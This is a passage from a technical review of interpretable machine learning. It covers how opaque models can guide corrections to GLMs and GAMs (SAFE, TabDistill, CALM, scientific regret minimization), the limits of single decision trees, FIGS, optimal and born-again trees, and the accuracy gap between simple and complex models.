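The other approach uses an opaque model to guide the corrections, so the analyst does not have to guess what is wrong. In *SAFE ML*, Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues (2019) proposed training the opaque model first, measuring how its predictions change with each feature, and using the results to build new features for a simple model. SAFE stands for surrogate-assisted feature extraction.

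The method relies on partial dependence, which is the opaque model's average prediction when one feature is set to the same value in every row:

$$\bar{f}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat{f}(v, x_{i,-j})$$

Here $x_{i,-j}$ stands for all the other features of row $i$. A lender could set every applicant's age to 30, average the predicted risks, and repeat for other ages to draw a curve. SAFE finds where the curve changes level and cuts the feature into intervals there. For a feature with categories, such as occupation, it merges categories with similar predictions. It then fits a logistic or linear regression to the original outcomes, using the intervals and merged categories as yes/no features.

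In one artificial example with 500 rows, the outcome depended on two features. One had an effect that followed a step function with jumps at −3 and 2.5, and the other had 40 categories that formed three groups. Plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.897 and XGBoost 0.982. After SAFE had used XGBoost to find roughly the right steps and groups, logistic regression reached 0.989. It could outperform XGBoost because it had far fewer parameters to estimate.

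Results on other data varied. In predicting the energy efficiency of buildings, XGBoost cut the mean squared error by a factor of 43 compared with linear regression, and SAFE cut it by a factor of nine. Gosiewska and colleagues split the data into training and test sets only once. They also chose the number of intervals by performance on the test data, which favours the repaired models.

Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) ran a larger test in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, using ten splits of each of 30 classification datasets. The table shows the average AUC on six of the datasets.

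| Dataset | Plain logistic regression | Tuned boosted trees | Logistic regression with SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Electricity | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| EEG eye state | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Mozilla4 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Gina agnostic | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

SAFE closed 65% to 78% of the gap on the first three datasets. It closed almost none of it on the next two, and on tic-tac-toe it made a simple model that was already perfect much worse. With scores rounded to two decimals, the repaired model did not beat the tuned boosted trees on any of the 30 datasets. It tied with them on eight and scored lower on 22. It beat plain logistic regression on nine datasets and did worse on 15.

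*Simpler is better* (2021), the published version by Gosiewska, Kozak and Biecek, concludes that a complex model can very often be simplified without losing performance. The preprint's figures support a weaker conclusion, that SAFE helps where curved effects leave plain logistic regression far behind. Gosiewska and Biecek found no statistically significant loss of AUC, but their test did not account for which scores came from the same dataset. AUCs ranged from about 0.5 to 1 across datasets, so such a test can easily miss a small, consistent loss.

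All the boosted trees in this benchmark were stumps, so the complex model was itself a GAM. A logistic regression with fine enough intervals could have reproduced it exactly. The failure on Mozilla4 must therefore come from intervals that were too coarse, not from joint effects that a simple model cannot express.

Another opaque model in the benchmark, a support vector machine, could represent interactions. It had an AUC of 1.00 on MONK-1, an artificial problem where the answer depends partly on whether two features are equal. Plain logistic regression had 0.70, and SAFE guided by the support vector machine had 0.71. Partial dependence averages over all the other features, which removes the information this problem requires.

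### Adding interactions for insurance prices

*When stakes are high* (Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté, 2020) extends the idea to interactions. Insurers often have to explain their prices to a regulator, so many use GLMs. The procedure starts from boosted trees that predict how many claims each driver will make, and produces a Poisson GLM with a log link.

For each feature, it groups values with similar partial dependence by minimising

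$$\sum_{v} w_v\left(\bar{f}_j(v) - \tilde{f}_j(v)\right)^2 + \gamma \log k$$

where $w_v$ is the share of drivers with value $v$, $\tilde{f}_j(v)$ is the average partial dependence in the group containing $v$, and $k$ is the number of groups. The penalty $\gamma$ controls how coarse the groups are, and a feature left with one group drops out of the model. The procedure then takes the pairs of features that interact most strongly in the boosted trees. For each pair it subtracts the two separate effects from the joint one and groups what remains in the same way. Finally, it fits the GLM to the actual claims, and cross-validation on those claims determines the penalties.

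Henckaerts and colleagues tested this on six motor insurance portfolios of 67,856 to 677,925 drivers. They measured accuracy by Poisson deviance, a measure of misfit for counts. The GLM's deviance was on average 0.64% higher than the boosted trees', and the gap ranged from 0.03% to 1.80% across the portfolios. A single tree of depth up to four was 1.97% worse than the boosted trees, and a linear model was 4.79% worse, but both had been trained to imitate the boosted trees' predictions instead of being trained on the claims.

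The comparison omits an ordinary Poisson GLM fitted directly to the claims, so it cannot show how much accuracy the guidance recovered. The linear model is a poor substitute because its lower accuracy may come from the wrong link function.

A loss of 0.64% is also hard to judge. In the largest portfolio, 95% of drivers made no claim, and which drivers did was largely a matter of chance. If boosted trees reduced the deviance of a constant prediction by 5%, for example, a model 0.64% worse than the trees would lose about an eighth of that improvement. The trees also had a depth of only two, so a GLM with pairwise terms could in principle reproduce their predictions.

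### Taking interactions from a foundation model

Jia and colleagues' method, TabDistill, chooses interaction terms using a much stronger opaque model, the foundation model TabPFN. The user gives TabPFN a table, and a second program, SPEX, hides various combinations of features in a row, records how the prediction changes, and approximates the changes with a few terms, each involving a small set of features. TabDistill repeats this for many rows, counts how often each set appears, and passes the most frequent sets to an explainable boosting machine (EBM). The EBM learns the shape of each term from the original data, so TabPFN affects only which terms the EBM contains.

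The tests used 79 datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. On the regression tasks from PMLB, a public collection of datasets, Jia and colleagues ranked six models by MAE on each dataset and averaged the ranks:

| Model | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| EBM with four TabDistill interactions | 2.26 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| PyGAM with the same four interactions | 4.65 |
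| Decision tree | 4.78 |

An interpretable model, the EBM, beat XGBoost on average but did not beat TabPFN. The ranks do not show how large the differences are. The table also omits an EBM with interactions chosen in the usual way, so TabDistill may have contributed little to the EBM's lead over XGBoost. PyGAM, another program for fitting GAMs, used the same TabDistill interactions and ranked below linear regression, which suggests that how a model learns its curves matters at least as much as which terms it includes.

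Jia and colleagues isolated the choice of terms by ranking nine ways of selecting interactions for the same EBM, including its standard method, FAST. With only one interaction allowed, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.82 by MAE on the regression tasks and FAST 3.56. With eight allowed, the ranks were 4.23 and 4.91, so good selection matters most when the model may contain only a few terms. For classification, TabDistill had a better average rank than FAST by accuracy at every number of interactions, but FAST was slightly ahead by AUC at five and six.

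TabDistill can also find joint effects of three features, which FAST cannot. In data on the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500s, it selected longitude, latitude and model type together, because the geographical pattern of prices differed between sporty and ordinary versions. An analyst might get the same benefit by adding a column for region, which would turn the three-way term into a two-way one. Jia and colleagues caution that TabDistill can reproduce TabPFN's mistakes and may pass on spurious interactions.

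*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives the clearest figures on how much of the accuracy gap this kind of guidance closes. Its method, CALM, uses XGBoost to find conditions under which a feature's effect changes, then fits a separate curve for each condition. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. CALM was at least as accurate as a GAM on all 24 datasets, allowing for chance variation between test runs. Where XGBoost was more accurate than the GAM, CALM closed a median of 37% of the gap in regression and 31% in classification.

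Finer conditions raised the median share of lost accuracy recovered in regression to 49%. An EBM with pairwise terms was more accurate than CALM on eight of the 14 regression datasets, so some of the remaining gap comes from CALM's restriction to separate curves. CALM also cannot find an interaction that XGBoost has missed.

### Finding missing features

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used an opaque model to discover features that nobody had put into the simple one. Analysts usually look for missing features among the cases where a model's prediction is furthest from the data. In a large dataset, many of these cases are just noise. If $f$ is the true relationship, $g$ the simple model and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise, then

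$$E\left[(y-g)^2\right] = E\left[(f-g)^2\right] + \sigma^2$$

Scientific regret minimization compares the simple model with the predictions $\hat{f}$ of an opaque model instead:

$$E\left[(\hat{f}-g)^2\right] = E\left[(f-g)^2\right] + 2E\left[(f-g)(\hat{f}-f)\right] + E\left[(\hat{f}-f)^2\right]$$

The second comparison removes the noise but introduces the opaque model's errors. Agrawal and colleagues argue that it is the better guide when the last two terms sum to less than $\sigma^2$, which should happen with a large enough dataset.

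That condition is not quite sufficient. It would hold if the opaque model made exactly the same errors as the simple one, but then the two models would never disagree and comparing them would be uninformative. Agrawal and colleagues waited until the opaque model predicted better than the simple one, which excludes this case.

The researchers applied the method to 15.2 million decisions from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars. Participants chose which of two groups of pedestrians a car should spare. The simple model assigned a value to each of 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, and penalties for swerving and crossing illegally. It added these up for each side and used logistic regression to turn the difference into the probability that a participant would spare a given side. The opaque model was a neural network with more than 3,000 parameters.

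The largest disagreement between the simple model and the data was probably due to a faulty record. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants were recorded as choosing to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% made that choice, so the network's prediction of 17% was more credible than the recorded figure.

The simple model disagreed most with the network when swerving would save a person who was crossing illegally but kill an animal that was crossing legally. Most participants would swerve, but the model often predicted that they would not, because the two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between the person and the animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals and five similar rules, such as one that favours the young over the old. They then repeated the comparison three times.

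| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original simple model | 0.756 | 0.814 |
| With six rules | 0.760 | 0.823 |
| With further rules | 0.764 | 0.825 |
| With two-way combinations | 0.764 | 0.829 |
| With three-way combinations | 0.768 | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 0.768 | 0.833 |

The simple model matched the network's accuracy and closed 84% of the gap in AUC. This is the best real example of a correction that recovers lost accuracy, because it compares the same model before and after on the same data. The result also fits the compensation view well. Agrawal and colleagues note that the new rules are at least as complex as twenty-way interactions of the original features, because whether a dilemma sets humans against animals depends on all the characters in it. A single yes/no column expresses each rule, but an analyst who counted interactions would have thought the network's advantage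 irreducibly complex.

The conditions were unusually good, though. The Moral Machine's designers deliberately built its dilemmas around those first six contrasts, so there was a simple structure to find. Few datasets have 15 million rows, and on small samples the network predicted worse than the simple model and could not have guided corrections to it. The later steps also added ordinary interactions.

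Searching for patterns in this way can produce chance findings, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of the patterns in new, preregistered experiments. The first tested whether people protect criminals less than other humans. In all 18 comparisons, participants were significantly less likely to save a criminal over a dog than to save another person over a dog. Three of four predicted differences appeared in the second experiment, on children who cross illegally, and four of four appeared in the third, on how people judge pedestrians when there is no crossing signal.

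### Dividing a gap into steps

None of these studies separates all the possible causes of an accuracy gap on one dataset. An analyst can do so by fitting five models in order:

1. A carefully tuned GLM with the usual link function.
2. The same GLM with the best of several link functions.
3. A GAM with that link.
4. The GAM with pairwise terms.
5. A tuned opaque model.

The analyst must train and test all five models on the same rows and measure their errors on the same scale, which means converting a log-price model's predictions to dollars. Mean squared error is the best measure for dividing the gap because noise cancels when the analyst subtracts one model's error from another's, which does not happen with RMSE.

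Koike (2026) published results in *BAM* that cover most of these steps. One of the datasets, Bike Sharing, has 17,379 rows of bicycle rentals with 13 features. The RMSEs in the table are averages over five test runs. The mean squared errors are the squares of those averages, an approximation that is close enough for this purpose.

| Model | RMSE | Mean squared error | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
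| Linear regression | 141.9 | 20,138 | – |
| GAM (EBM without pairs) | 99.8 | 9,967 | 55% |
| EBM with pairs | 49.4 | 2,443 | 41% |
| XGBoost | 40.6 | 1,651 | 4% |

Interpretable models thus recover about 96% of the improvement. By RMSE, the last step would account for 9% of the gap instead of 4%.

Every share in the table depends on the baseline model. Koike treated the hour as a number, so the linear regression could only fit rentals that rise or fall steadily from midnight to midnight. A careful analyst would give each hour its own coefficient. That model would still be a GLM, and it would capture much of the 55% attributed to curves. Part of the gap between linear regression and XGBoost is therefore due to a weak baseline.

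The table has no step for the link function, although a log link is a natural choice for counts. If a log link improved the GLM, the reason might be that effects multiply rather than add. But a log link also turns every straight line into an exponential curve, which alone could explain the improvement. To tell these explanations apart, the analyst can fit the GAM with both links, since its curves can bend under either. If the log link still predicts better, the reason is probably how the effects combine or how the outcomes scatter.

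The order of the steps also matters. In the gemstone example, either a pairwise term or a log link removes the whole error, so whichever the analyst tries first will appear to be the correction that was needed. Testing the link first means trying the simpler explanation first, since changing the link adds no coefficients.

An improvement from the GAM shows that straight lines were wrong, but it does not prove that the fitted curves are the true effects. For example, if warm months are also holiday months, the temperature curve may partly reflect the effect of holidays.

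The pairwise step shows that features interact on the chosen scale. On Bike Sharing, a log link might remove some of the 41%, but not all of it. In the CALM model of the same data, moving from 8 am to 10 am lowers predicted rentals by 353 on working days but raises them by 134 on days off, and no link function can remove such a reversal.

The relationship may still be simple. Commuters and leisure riders may follow two simple patterns whose sum looks like an interaction, and a column that marks commuting hours might replace most of the joint term, as the new rules did for the Moral Machine. The EBM's default setting allows 65 of the 78 possible pairs on this dataset, so the result does not show that a few well-chosen pairs would be enough.

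The final 4% has the most possible causes. XGBoost may have found joint effects of three or more features, such as a working-day pattern that changed from one year to the next. The EBM may also have learned its pairwise terms imperfectly. A boosted ensemble limited to depth two can help distinguish these causes because, like the EBM, it has no interactions among three features. If a well-tuned one matched the full XGBoost model, the gap would come from the EBM's fitting method. If deeper trees were still clearly better, the data would contain joint effects beyond pairs on the model's link scale, although a better link, a missing column or a composite response could still explain them. If the last step were a foundation model, better prior assumptions would be another possible cause.

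In Koike's figures for California house prices, curves and pairwise terms were enough to match XGBoost. The RMSE was 0.728 for linear regression, 0.550 for the GAM, 0.462 for the EBM with pairs and 0.469 for XGBoost, and the last two differ by less than the variation between test runs. XGBoost ran on its default settings, so a tuned version might outperform the EBM.

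## Whether a single decision tree can match an opaque model

The corrections so far all applied to models that add effects together, and they changed the link function, let the effects follow different curves, or added terms. A single decision tree seems to need no such corrections, because it doesn't assume that effects add. The average outcome in a leaf is a sensible prediction whether effects add or multiply, and a tree can represent a sudden jump in the outcome as easily as a flat stretch. Taking the logarithm of a feature changes the tree's thresholds but not the groups it can form.

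The artificial datasets support this. A tree with four leaves reproduces the gemstone list exactly, on any scale. For the lion data, a tree of depth four has up to sixteen leaves, enough to hold the expected outcome for every combination of the four coins. With enough rows, it would match the boosted trees without anyone having to guess that the response was composite.

A single decision tree has difficulty matching an opaque model because it needs so many leaves. The mixed population has twelve coins, and a tree needs 4,096 leaves to give every expected outcome exactly. A tree also learns each leaf's prediction only from the rows in that leaf, so it has to learn an effect again in every branch, even if the effect is the same throughout the data.

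### The cost of a simple sum

The ten-coin dataset from Panton and colleagues is very simple. It has 1,000 rows, and the outcome is the number of heads plus noise with a variance of 1. Turning over any one coin changes the expected outcome by one, so a tree that predicts the expected outcome exactly cannot put two combinations that differ in a single coin in the same leaf. It must therefore test all ten coins on every path, which takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves, more than there are rows.

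A smaller tree can only approximate the rule. Suppose it asks about $k$ coins on each path. The rows in a leaf still differ in the other $10-k$ coins, and each fair coin has a variance of 0.25, so predicting one number for the whole leaf costs $0.25(10-k)$ in squared error. The tree also has to estimate that number from the roughly $1000/2^k$ rows in the leaf, whose outcomes have a variance of $1 + 0.25(10-k)$. The variance of an average is the variance of a single outcome divided by the number of rows. Beyond the unavoidable noise, the expected squared error is therefore

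$$\text{excess error} \approx \underbrace{0.25(10-k)}_{\text{coins not asked about}} + \underbrace{\frac{2^k}{1000}\bigl(1 + 0.25(10-k)\bigr)}_{\text{noisy leaf averages}}$$

| Coins asked about ($k$) | Leaves | Rows per leaf | Error from other coins | Error in leaf averages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 62.5 | 1.50 | 0.04 | 1.54 |
| 6 | 64 | 15.6 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.13 |
| 7 | 128 | 7.8 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
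| 8 | 256 | 3.9 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 9 | 512 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The best tree has a total excess error close to 0.9. A linear model has eleven coefficients to estimate, each of which adds about 1/1000 to the error, so its excess error is about 0.011. The best tree's excess error is about 80 times as large, and that of a 16-leaf tree, which a person could still read comfortably, is about 140 times as large.

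The formula is rough when leaves hold few rows. At depth eight the average leaf has about four rows, but by chance some have one or none, and averages of one or two rows are very noisy. Allowing for this raises the best total to about 1.0. At depth ten, more than a third of the leaves would receive no rows. Predicting five heads for every row has an excess error of 2.5, so the best tree removes only about 60% of the avoidable error.

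With about 93,000 rows of data, the full tree of 1,024 leaves would be as accurate as the linear model is with 1,000 rows, but it would still be unreadable. Yes/no outcomes make the task only slightly easier. To decide whether at least six of the ten coins show heads, a tree can end a path after six heads or five tails, but the smallest exact tree still has 462 leaves.

### A limit on all trees

Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021), in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models*, prove that this weakness is general. They assume that the outcome is a sum of smooth curves, one per feature, plus noise of constant variance. At least $s$ of the curves must have a real slope over some interval, and the features must be continuous and spread over the ranges in question. Each leaf must be large enough to expect at least one row. The tree is "honest", meaning that one sample determines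 the leaves and another supplies the averages. Under these conditions, the excess squared error of any tree is at least

$$c\cdot n^{-2/(s+2)}$$

where $n$ is the number of rows and $c$ does not depend on $n$.

The exponent comes from balancing two errors. Suppose each leaf has width $w$ along each of the $s$ features. The outcome varies within a leaf by an amount proportional to $w$, which gives a squared error proportional to $w^2$. Filling the space takes about $w^{-s}$ leaves, so each holds about $n w^s$ rows, and the squared error of its average is proportional to $1/(n w^s)$. Narrower leaves reduce the first error and increase the second. The two balance when $w = n^{-1/(s+2)}$, and the total squared error is then proportional to $n^{-2/(s+2)}$.

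Methods that assume an additive model can do far better than a tree. Unless there are a great many irrelevant features, their error can shrink in proportion to $n^{-2/3}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, regardless of how many features are relevant. Halving that error takes about 2.8 times as much data. With ten relevant features, a tree's error shrinks only in proportion to $n^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. With twenty, it takes about 2,000 times as much.

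The bound applies even if someone who knows the true curves chooses the leaves, so a poor search for splits does not explain the weakness. Tan, Agarwal and Yu attribute it to averaging outcomes within each leaf separately, which ignores information in other leaves about the same effect. This limits Rudin's reply to Breiman that CART failed to find the best trees. Better search can improve a tree, but on additive data even the best tree needs far more rows than an additive model does.

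Another of their theorems covers features of any kind and puts a floor under the ten-coin example. No honest tree can have an expected excess error below about 0.51 there with 1,000 rows, which is still 46 times the linear model's. (Their dedicated formula for yes/no features gives a negative number at this sample size, so it is uninformative.)

In simulations with 50 features, of which 10 or 20 mattered, the error of honest CART trees fell almost as fast as the bound permits. Ordinary CART trees, which use the same rows for splits and averages, had higher errors that fell at a similar rate. The error of random forests fell much faster with more data, though still more slowly than that of the best methods for additive data. Averaging many different trees recovers some of the information that each tree wastes, which helps explain why ensembles beat single trees even when there are no interactions.

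The theorem applies only to additive data. If the true function assigns a constant outcome to each of a few groups, a small tree can represent it exactly, but a GAM may not be able to.

### Adding up a few small trees

Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums*, propose a remedy called FIGS, which grows several small trees at once and adds their predictions. Their example is an outcome that gains 1 if the first feature is positive and another 1 if the second and third are both positive. Two small trees can represent this with three splits, one for the first part and two for the second. A single tree needs five, because it must repeat the second part on both sides of the first split. In general, a single tree that reproduces a sum of unrelated trees needs about as many leaves as the product of their leaf counts. For example, a single tree equivalent to ten one-split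 trees, which have 20 leaves in total, has $2^{10}$ leaves.

FIGS builds its model one split at a time:

1. It subtracts the current prediction from the outcome in every row, which leaves the residuals.
2. For every leaf of every existing tree, it finds the split that would reduce the squared residuals most. It does the same for a new tree that so far has no splits.
3. It makes only the best of these splits, and adds the average residual on each side to the prediction there.
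4. It repeats these steps until the model reaches a limit on the total number of splits.

Boosting finishes one tree before it starts the next and never returns to it. In FIGS, all the trees compete for each new split.

On the ten-coin data, FIGS first splits on one of the coins. Extending that tree with a split on another coin would divide only half of the rows and reduce the average squared error by 0.125. Starting a new tree with that split divides all the rows and reduces the error by 0.25, so FIGS starts a new tree. After ten splits it has ten stumps, which is the correct model. On the gemstone list, FIGS keeps to one tree because colour matters much more for large stones. After a split on size, splitting the large stones by colour reduces the total squared error by 45,000, while starting a new tree with a split on colour reduces it by 40,000.

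Tan, Singh and colleagues also prove that the lower bound does not apply to sums of trees. Suppose the outcome is a sum of smooth functions of separate, independent groups of features. With the best choice of leaves, the error of a sum of trees shrinks at a rate that depends on the size of the largest group, not on the total number of features. When every group has one feature, the rate is $n^{-2/3}$, the same as for a GAM. With unlimited data, each tree that FIGS grows uses features from only one group. The theorems do not guarantee that FIGS finds the best leaves in a limited sample.

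Across six classification and nine regression datasets, FIGS was more accurate on average than the other split-based methods tested, including CART and boosted stumps, when very few splits were allowed. Its lead was larger on the larger datasets. With fewer than 15 splits, it beat a random forest of 100 trees on data about credit and reoffending. On a diabetes dataset of 768 patients, it began to overfit after about ten splits.

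They also used FIGS to decide which children with suspected injuries need further examination. Missing a serious injury is much worse than a false alarm, so they required each model to detect a fixed share of the injuries (its sensitivity) and measured the share of uninjured children it cleared (its specificity). At 94% sensitivity for neck injuries, CART cleared 13.7% of the uninjured children and FIGS cleared 33.8%. At 98% sensitivity, FIGS was far ahead for neck injuries but slightly behind CART for head and abdominal injuries, where neither cleared more than about 2%.

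A variant called G-FIGS did even better on several of these tasks. It builds one model for children under two and another for older children, but trains each on all the patients, giving more weight to those who resemble that model's age group. For head injuries, at 92% sensitivity, it correctly ruled out injury in 42.0% of the uninjured children, compared with 23.8% for FIGS and 20.9% for CART. G-FIGS corrects for a mixed population, which is easier here because the data record each child's age.

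FIGS did not always match opaque models, so Tan, Singh and colleagues averaged 100 FIGS models, each trained on a random resample of the data, to compete with random forests and XGBoost across the board. With all methods on default settings, the averaged version's AUC was on average 0.015 higher than XGBoost's, but a hundred sums of trees are as opaque as any other ensemble. Like ordinary trees, FIGS uses a single feature for each split, so it needs many splits to approximate a diagonal boundary. A successor, *RO-FIGS*, allows splits that combine several features.

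### Searching for the best single tree

Where the truth does suit a single tree, a better search may still find a more accurate or smaller one. CART is a greedy algorithm, which means that it never revises a split. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, present an algorithm called GOSDT that compares whole trees. In its basic version, it minimises

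$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda\cdot(\text{number of leaves})$$

where the user chooses the penalty $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, another leaf is worthwhile only if it corrects more than 1% of the cases.

In the puzzle about an odd number of heads among three coins, no first split improves a greedy algorithm's predictions. An optimal search with $\lambda = 0.01$ gives a tree with no questions a score of 0.51 and the full tree with eight leaves a score of 0.08, where lower is better.

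GOSDT avoids building every possible tree by calculating the best score an unfinished tree could reach. Suppose the best tree so far scores 0.20, and the finished leaves of a partly built tree already misclassify 19% of the cases. Even if the rest of that tree made no errors, its score with three leaves would be 0.22. GOSDT can therefore discard it and every tree that extends it. The algorithm also stores the solution for each group of cases it has solved, because different sequences of questions often lead to the same group.

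An "optimal" tree is optimal only for the training data and the thresholds that the search considers. Some programs save time by ruling out thresholds between neighbouring cases of the same class. Lin and colleagues constructed a dataset on which this shortcut reduced the best possible training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. GOSDT can consider every threshold, but each one enlarges the search. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) describes a later version that uses a boosted ensemble to guess where to search.

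The main obstacle has been computing time. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, noticed that greedy splits do most harm near the top of a tree and little near the leaves. Their algorithm, SPLIT, therefore searches exhaustively only down to a certain depth and uses greedy splits below it. After choosing the top splits, it replaces the greedy parts with optimal ones. On bicycle rental data, with trees of depth up to five, SPLIT took about 10 seconds where GOSDT took about 1,000, and a simplified version took about one second, with negligible loss in accuracy.

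The accuracy gain from optimal search depends on how the trees are compared. Babbar and colleagues cite an average lead of one to two percentage points over greedy trees, and up to ten on some datasets. But van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, found that earlier studies disagreed mainly because some gave both kinds of tree the same depth limit and others let the greedy trees grow deeper. In one of those studies, optimal trees of depth four beat greedy trees of the same depth by one to two points, but greedy trees of depth up to ten were very slightly more accurate than the optimal ones.

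Their own experiments covered 109 real datasets and many artificial ones. On average, the optimal trees were smaller and more accurate than greedy ones. Part of the benefit came from minimising errors directly, which a greedy algorithm cannot do well. Suppose 30 of 100 borrowers default, and a question divides the borrowers into two groups of 50, with 8 and 22 defaults. The question is informative, but the best guess in both groups is still "repay", so the number of errors does not change. Greedy algorithms therefore use other measures that reward purer groups, and van der Linden and colleagues found that those measures made optimal trees less accurate.

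They also rejected two common objections to optimal trees. Optimal trees overfitted less than greedy ones when their sizes were properly tuned. More data did not make the two kinds of tree more alike. Without a depth limit, greedy trees eventually matched or exceeded the accuracy of optimal ones, but they remained larger.

Billa and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Across 79 classification datasets, greedy trees of depth up to six were slightly more accurate than GOSDT's, which were much smaller and took about 100 times as long to train. The benchmark may have disadvantaged GOSDT because it scored models by F1, which gives special weight to the positive class, and GOSDT was unusually sensitive to unequal class sizes. On Monk 2, an artificial problem that Rudin and colleagues use as an example, CART's tree had 16 leaves and GOSDT's had nine.

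Optimal search therefore mainly makes trees smaller. A gain of one or two points would have closed most of the small gap between single trees and random forests on Breiman's diabetes data, but little of the nine-point gap on his letter recognition data.

### Copying an ensemble into one tree

Another approach is to start with an accurate ensemble and look for a single tree that makes the same predictions. Breiman and Nong Shang suggested this in 1996 under the name "born again trees". They used an ensemble to create a new dataset, then grew a tree on it that came close to the ensemble's accuracy.

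Copying overcomes one of the two problems in the ten-coin example, the estimation error. A well-trained sum of stumps can label a million artificial rows, which gives a tree with 1,024 leaves plenty of rows in each leaf to learn from. The tree would then be as accurate as the stumps, but it would still have 1,024 leaves because copying doesn't change the shape of the rule.

In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) measured how large a single tree must be to copy an ensemble exactly. An ensemble's thresholds divide the space of possible cases into boxes, and its prediction is constant within each box. Their algorithm finds the smallest tree that matches the ensemble's prediction in every box. It solves the problem for small regions first, then combines the solutions, skipping splits that cannot lead to a smaller tree. Computing time still grows exponentially with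 the number of features.

They applied it to random forests of ten trees, each with a depth of at most three, on six datasets where such forests clearly beat a single CART tree. The table gives averages over ten divisions of the data.

| Dataset | Leaves in the forest | Exact tree, fewest leaves | Shallowest exact tree | Shallowest tree after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 890 | 2,279 | 36 |
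| COMPAS | 47 | 37 | 120 | 31 |
| FICO credit | 47 | 39 | 71 | 16 |
| HTRU2 (pulsars) | 43 | 12 | 20 | 13 |
| Diabetes | 54 | 170 | 460 | 79 |
| Seeds | 56 | 215 | 451 | 22 |

Exact trees with the fewest possible leaves averaged 227 leaves, over four times as many as the whole forest. Much of each tree dealt with cases that never occur, such as a pregnant man. Removing every split that had training cases on only one side reduced the shallowest exact trees from an average of 567 leaves to 33. The pruned trees averaged 0.803 accuracy on new cases, compared with 0.804 for the forests.

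This is the most encouraging result for single trees. On the credit data, a tree with about 16 leaves was as accurate as the forest it came from. Ordinary CART trees had done worse on these datasets, so the forests evidently helped to find better trees. But these forests had only ten shallow trees each, while the opaque models that win competitions have hundreds or thousands, often deeper ones. A single tree that copies a forest exactly can be as deep as all the forest's trees combined. The forests also predicted classes rather than amounts. A tree that copies a model of amounts needs a separate leaf wherever the predicted amount changes, even if the change affects no decision.

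### Instability

A single tree can also change a lot when the data change slightly. In the ten-coin data, all ten coins are equally good first questions, so noise determines which one comes first, and two analysts with separate samples would agree on it only one time in ten. Real features are rarely tied exactly, but several are often close, and a different first question changes which cases every later question applies to.

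In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) describe how a hospital doctor may come to trust a tree trained on a few hundred patients, then find that it looks completely different after retraining on a few hundred more. They attribute this instability to the Rashomon effect, in which many different trees perform well, so a small change in the data can change which one ranks best. Breiman's solution was to average many trees, but the result is no longer a single tree that a doctor can read.

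Bertsimas and Digalakis first needed a way to measure how much a tree has changed. They treat a tree as a collection of paths, each of which gives a range for every feature and a predicted class. For numerical features, the distance between two paths $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q) = \sum_j \frac{|u_j^p - u_j^q| + |l_j^p - l_j^q|}{2(u_j - l_j)} + \lambda\cdot[\text{the classes differ}]$$

where $l_j^p$ and $u_j^p$ are the lowest and highest values of feature $j$ that path $p$ allows, $l_j$ and $u_j$ are the lowest and highest possible values, and the bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. If ages run from 20 to 80, the paths "under 30, will default" and "under 40, will default" are $10/120$, or about 0.08, apart. If they predicted different classes, the distance would grow by $\lambda$, for which the researchers suggest twice the depth of the tree. The distance between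 two trees comes from the best way of pairing up their paths. Two trees that ask the same questions in a different order can therefore count as identical.

The method uses this distance to pick the most stable trees from a collection, whatever algorithm produced them. In six medical case studies, it made trees 38% more stable on average and reduced their predictive power by 4.6%. That loss is substantial for a model that already tends to perform worse than the ensembles. It is probably also larger than the typical gain from an optimal search, although the figures come from different datasets and measures.

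Sums of small trees may be less fragile than a single tree. When Tan, Singh and colleagues swapped up to 5% of the labels in the neck injury data, G-FIGS still selected similar features. On the ten-coin data, FIGS may split on the coins in any order, but it ends with nearly the same ten stumps each time.

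## How large the accuracy gap is on real data

Researchers have compared simple and complex models on real datasets for decades. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, took ten datasets and set the lowest error rates he could find beside those of linear discriminant analysis, a method from the 1930s that separates classes with a weighted sum of the features. Let $e_0$ be the error from always guessing the most common class, $e_s$ the simple model's error and $e_b$ the best known error. Hand's measure is

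$$\frac{e_0 - e_s}{e_0 - e_b}$$

or the share of the attainable improvement that the simple model achieves. It was usually over 90%.

The measure can make a large difference look small. If guessing has an error rate of 50% and the best model has 5%, a simple model with 9.5% achieves 90% of the best model's improvement over guessing but makes almost twice as many mistakes as the best model. Both sides of the comparison have also changed since 2006. Interpretable models now include GAMs with pairwise terms, and the most accurate opaque models are tabular foundation models.

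### Additive models against common opaque models

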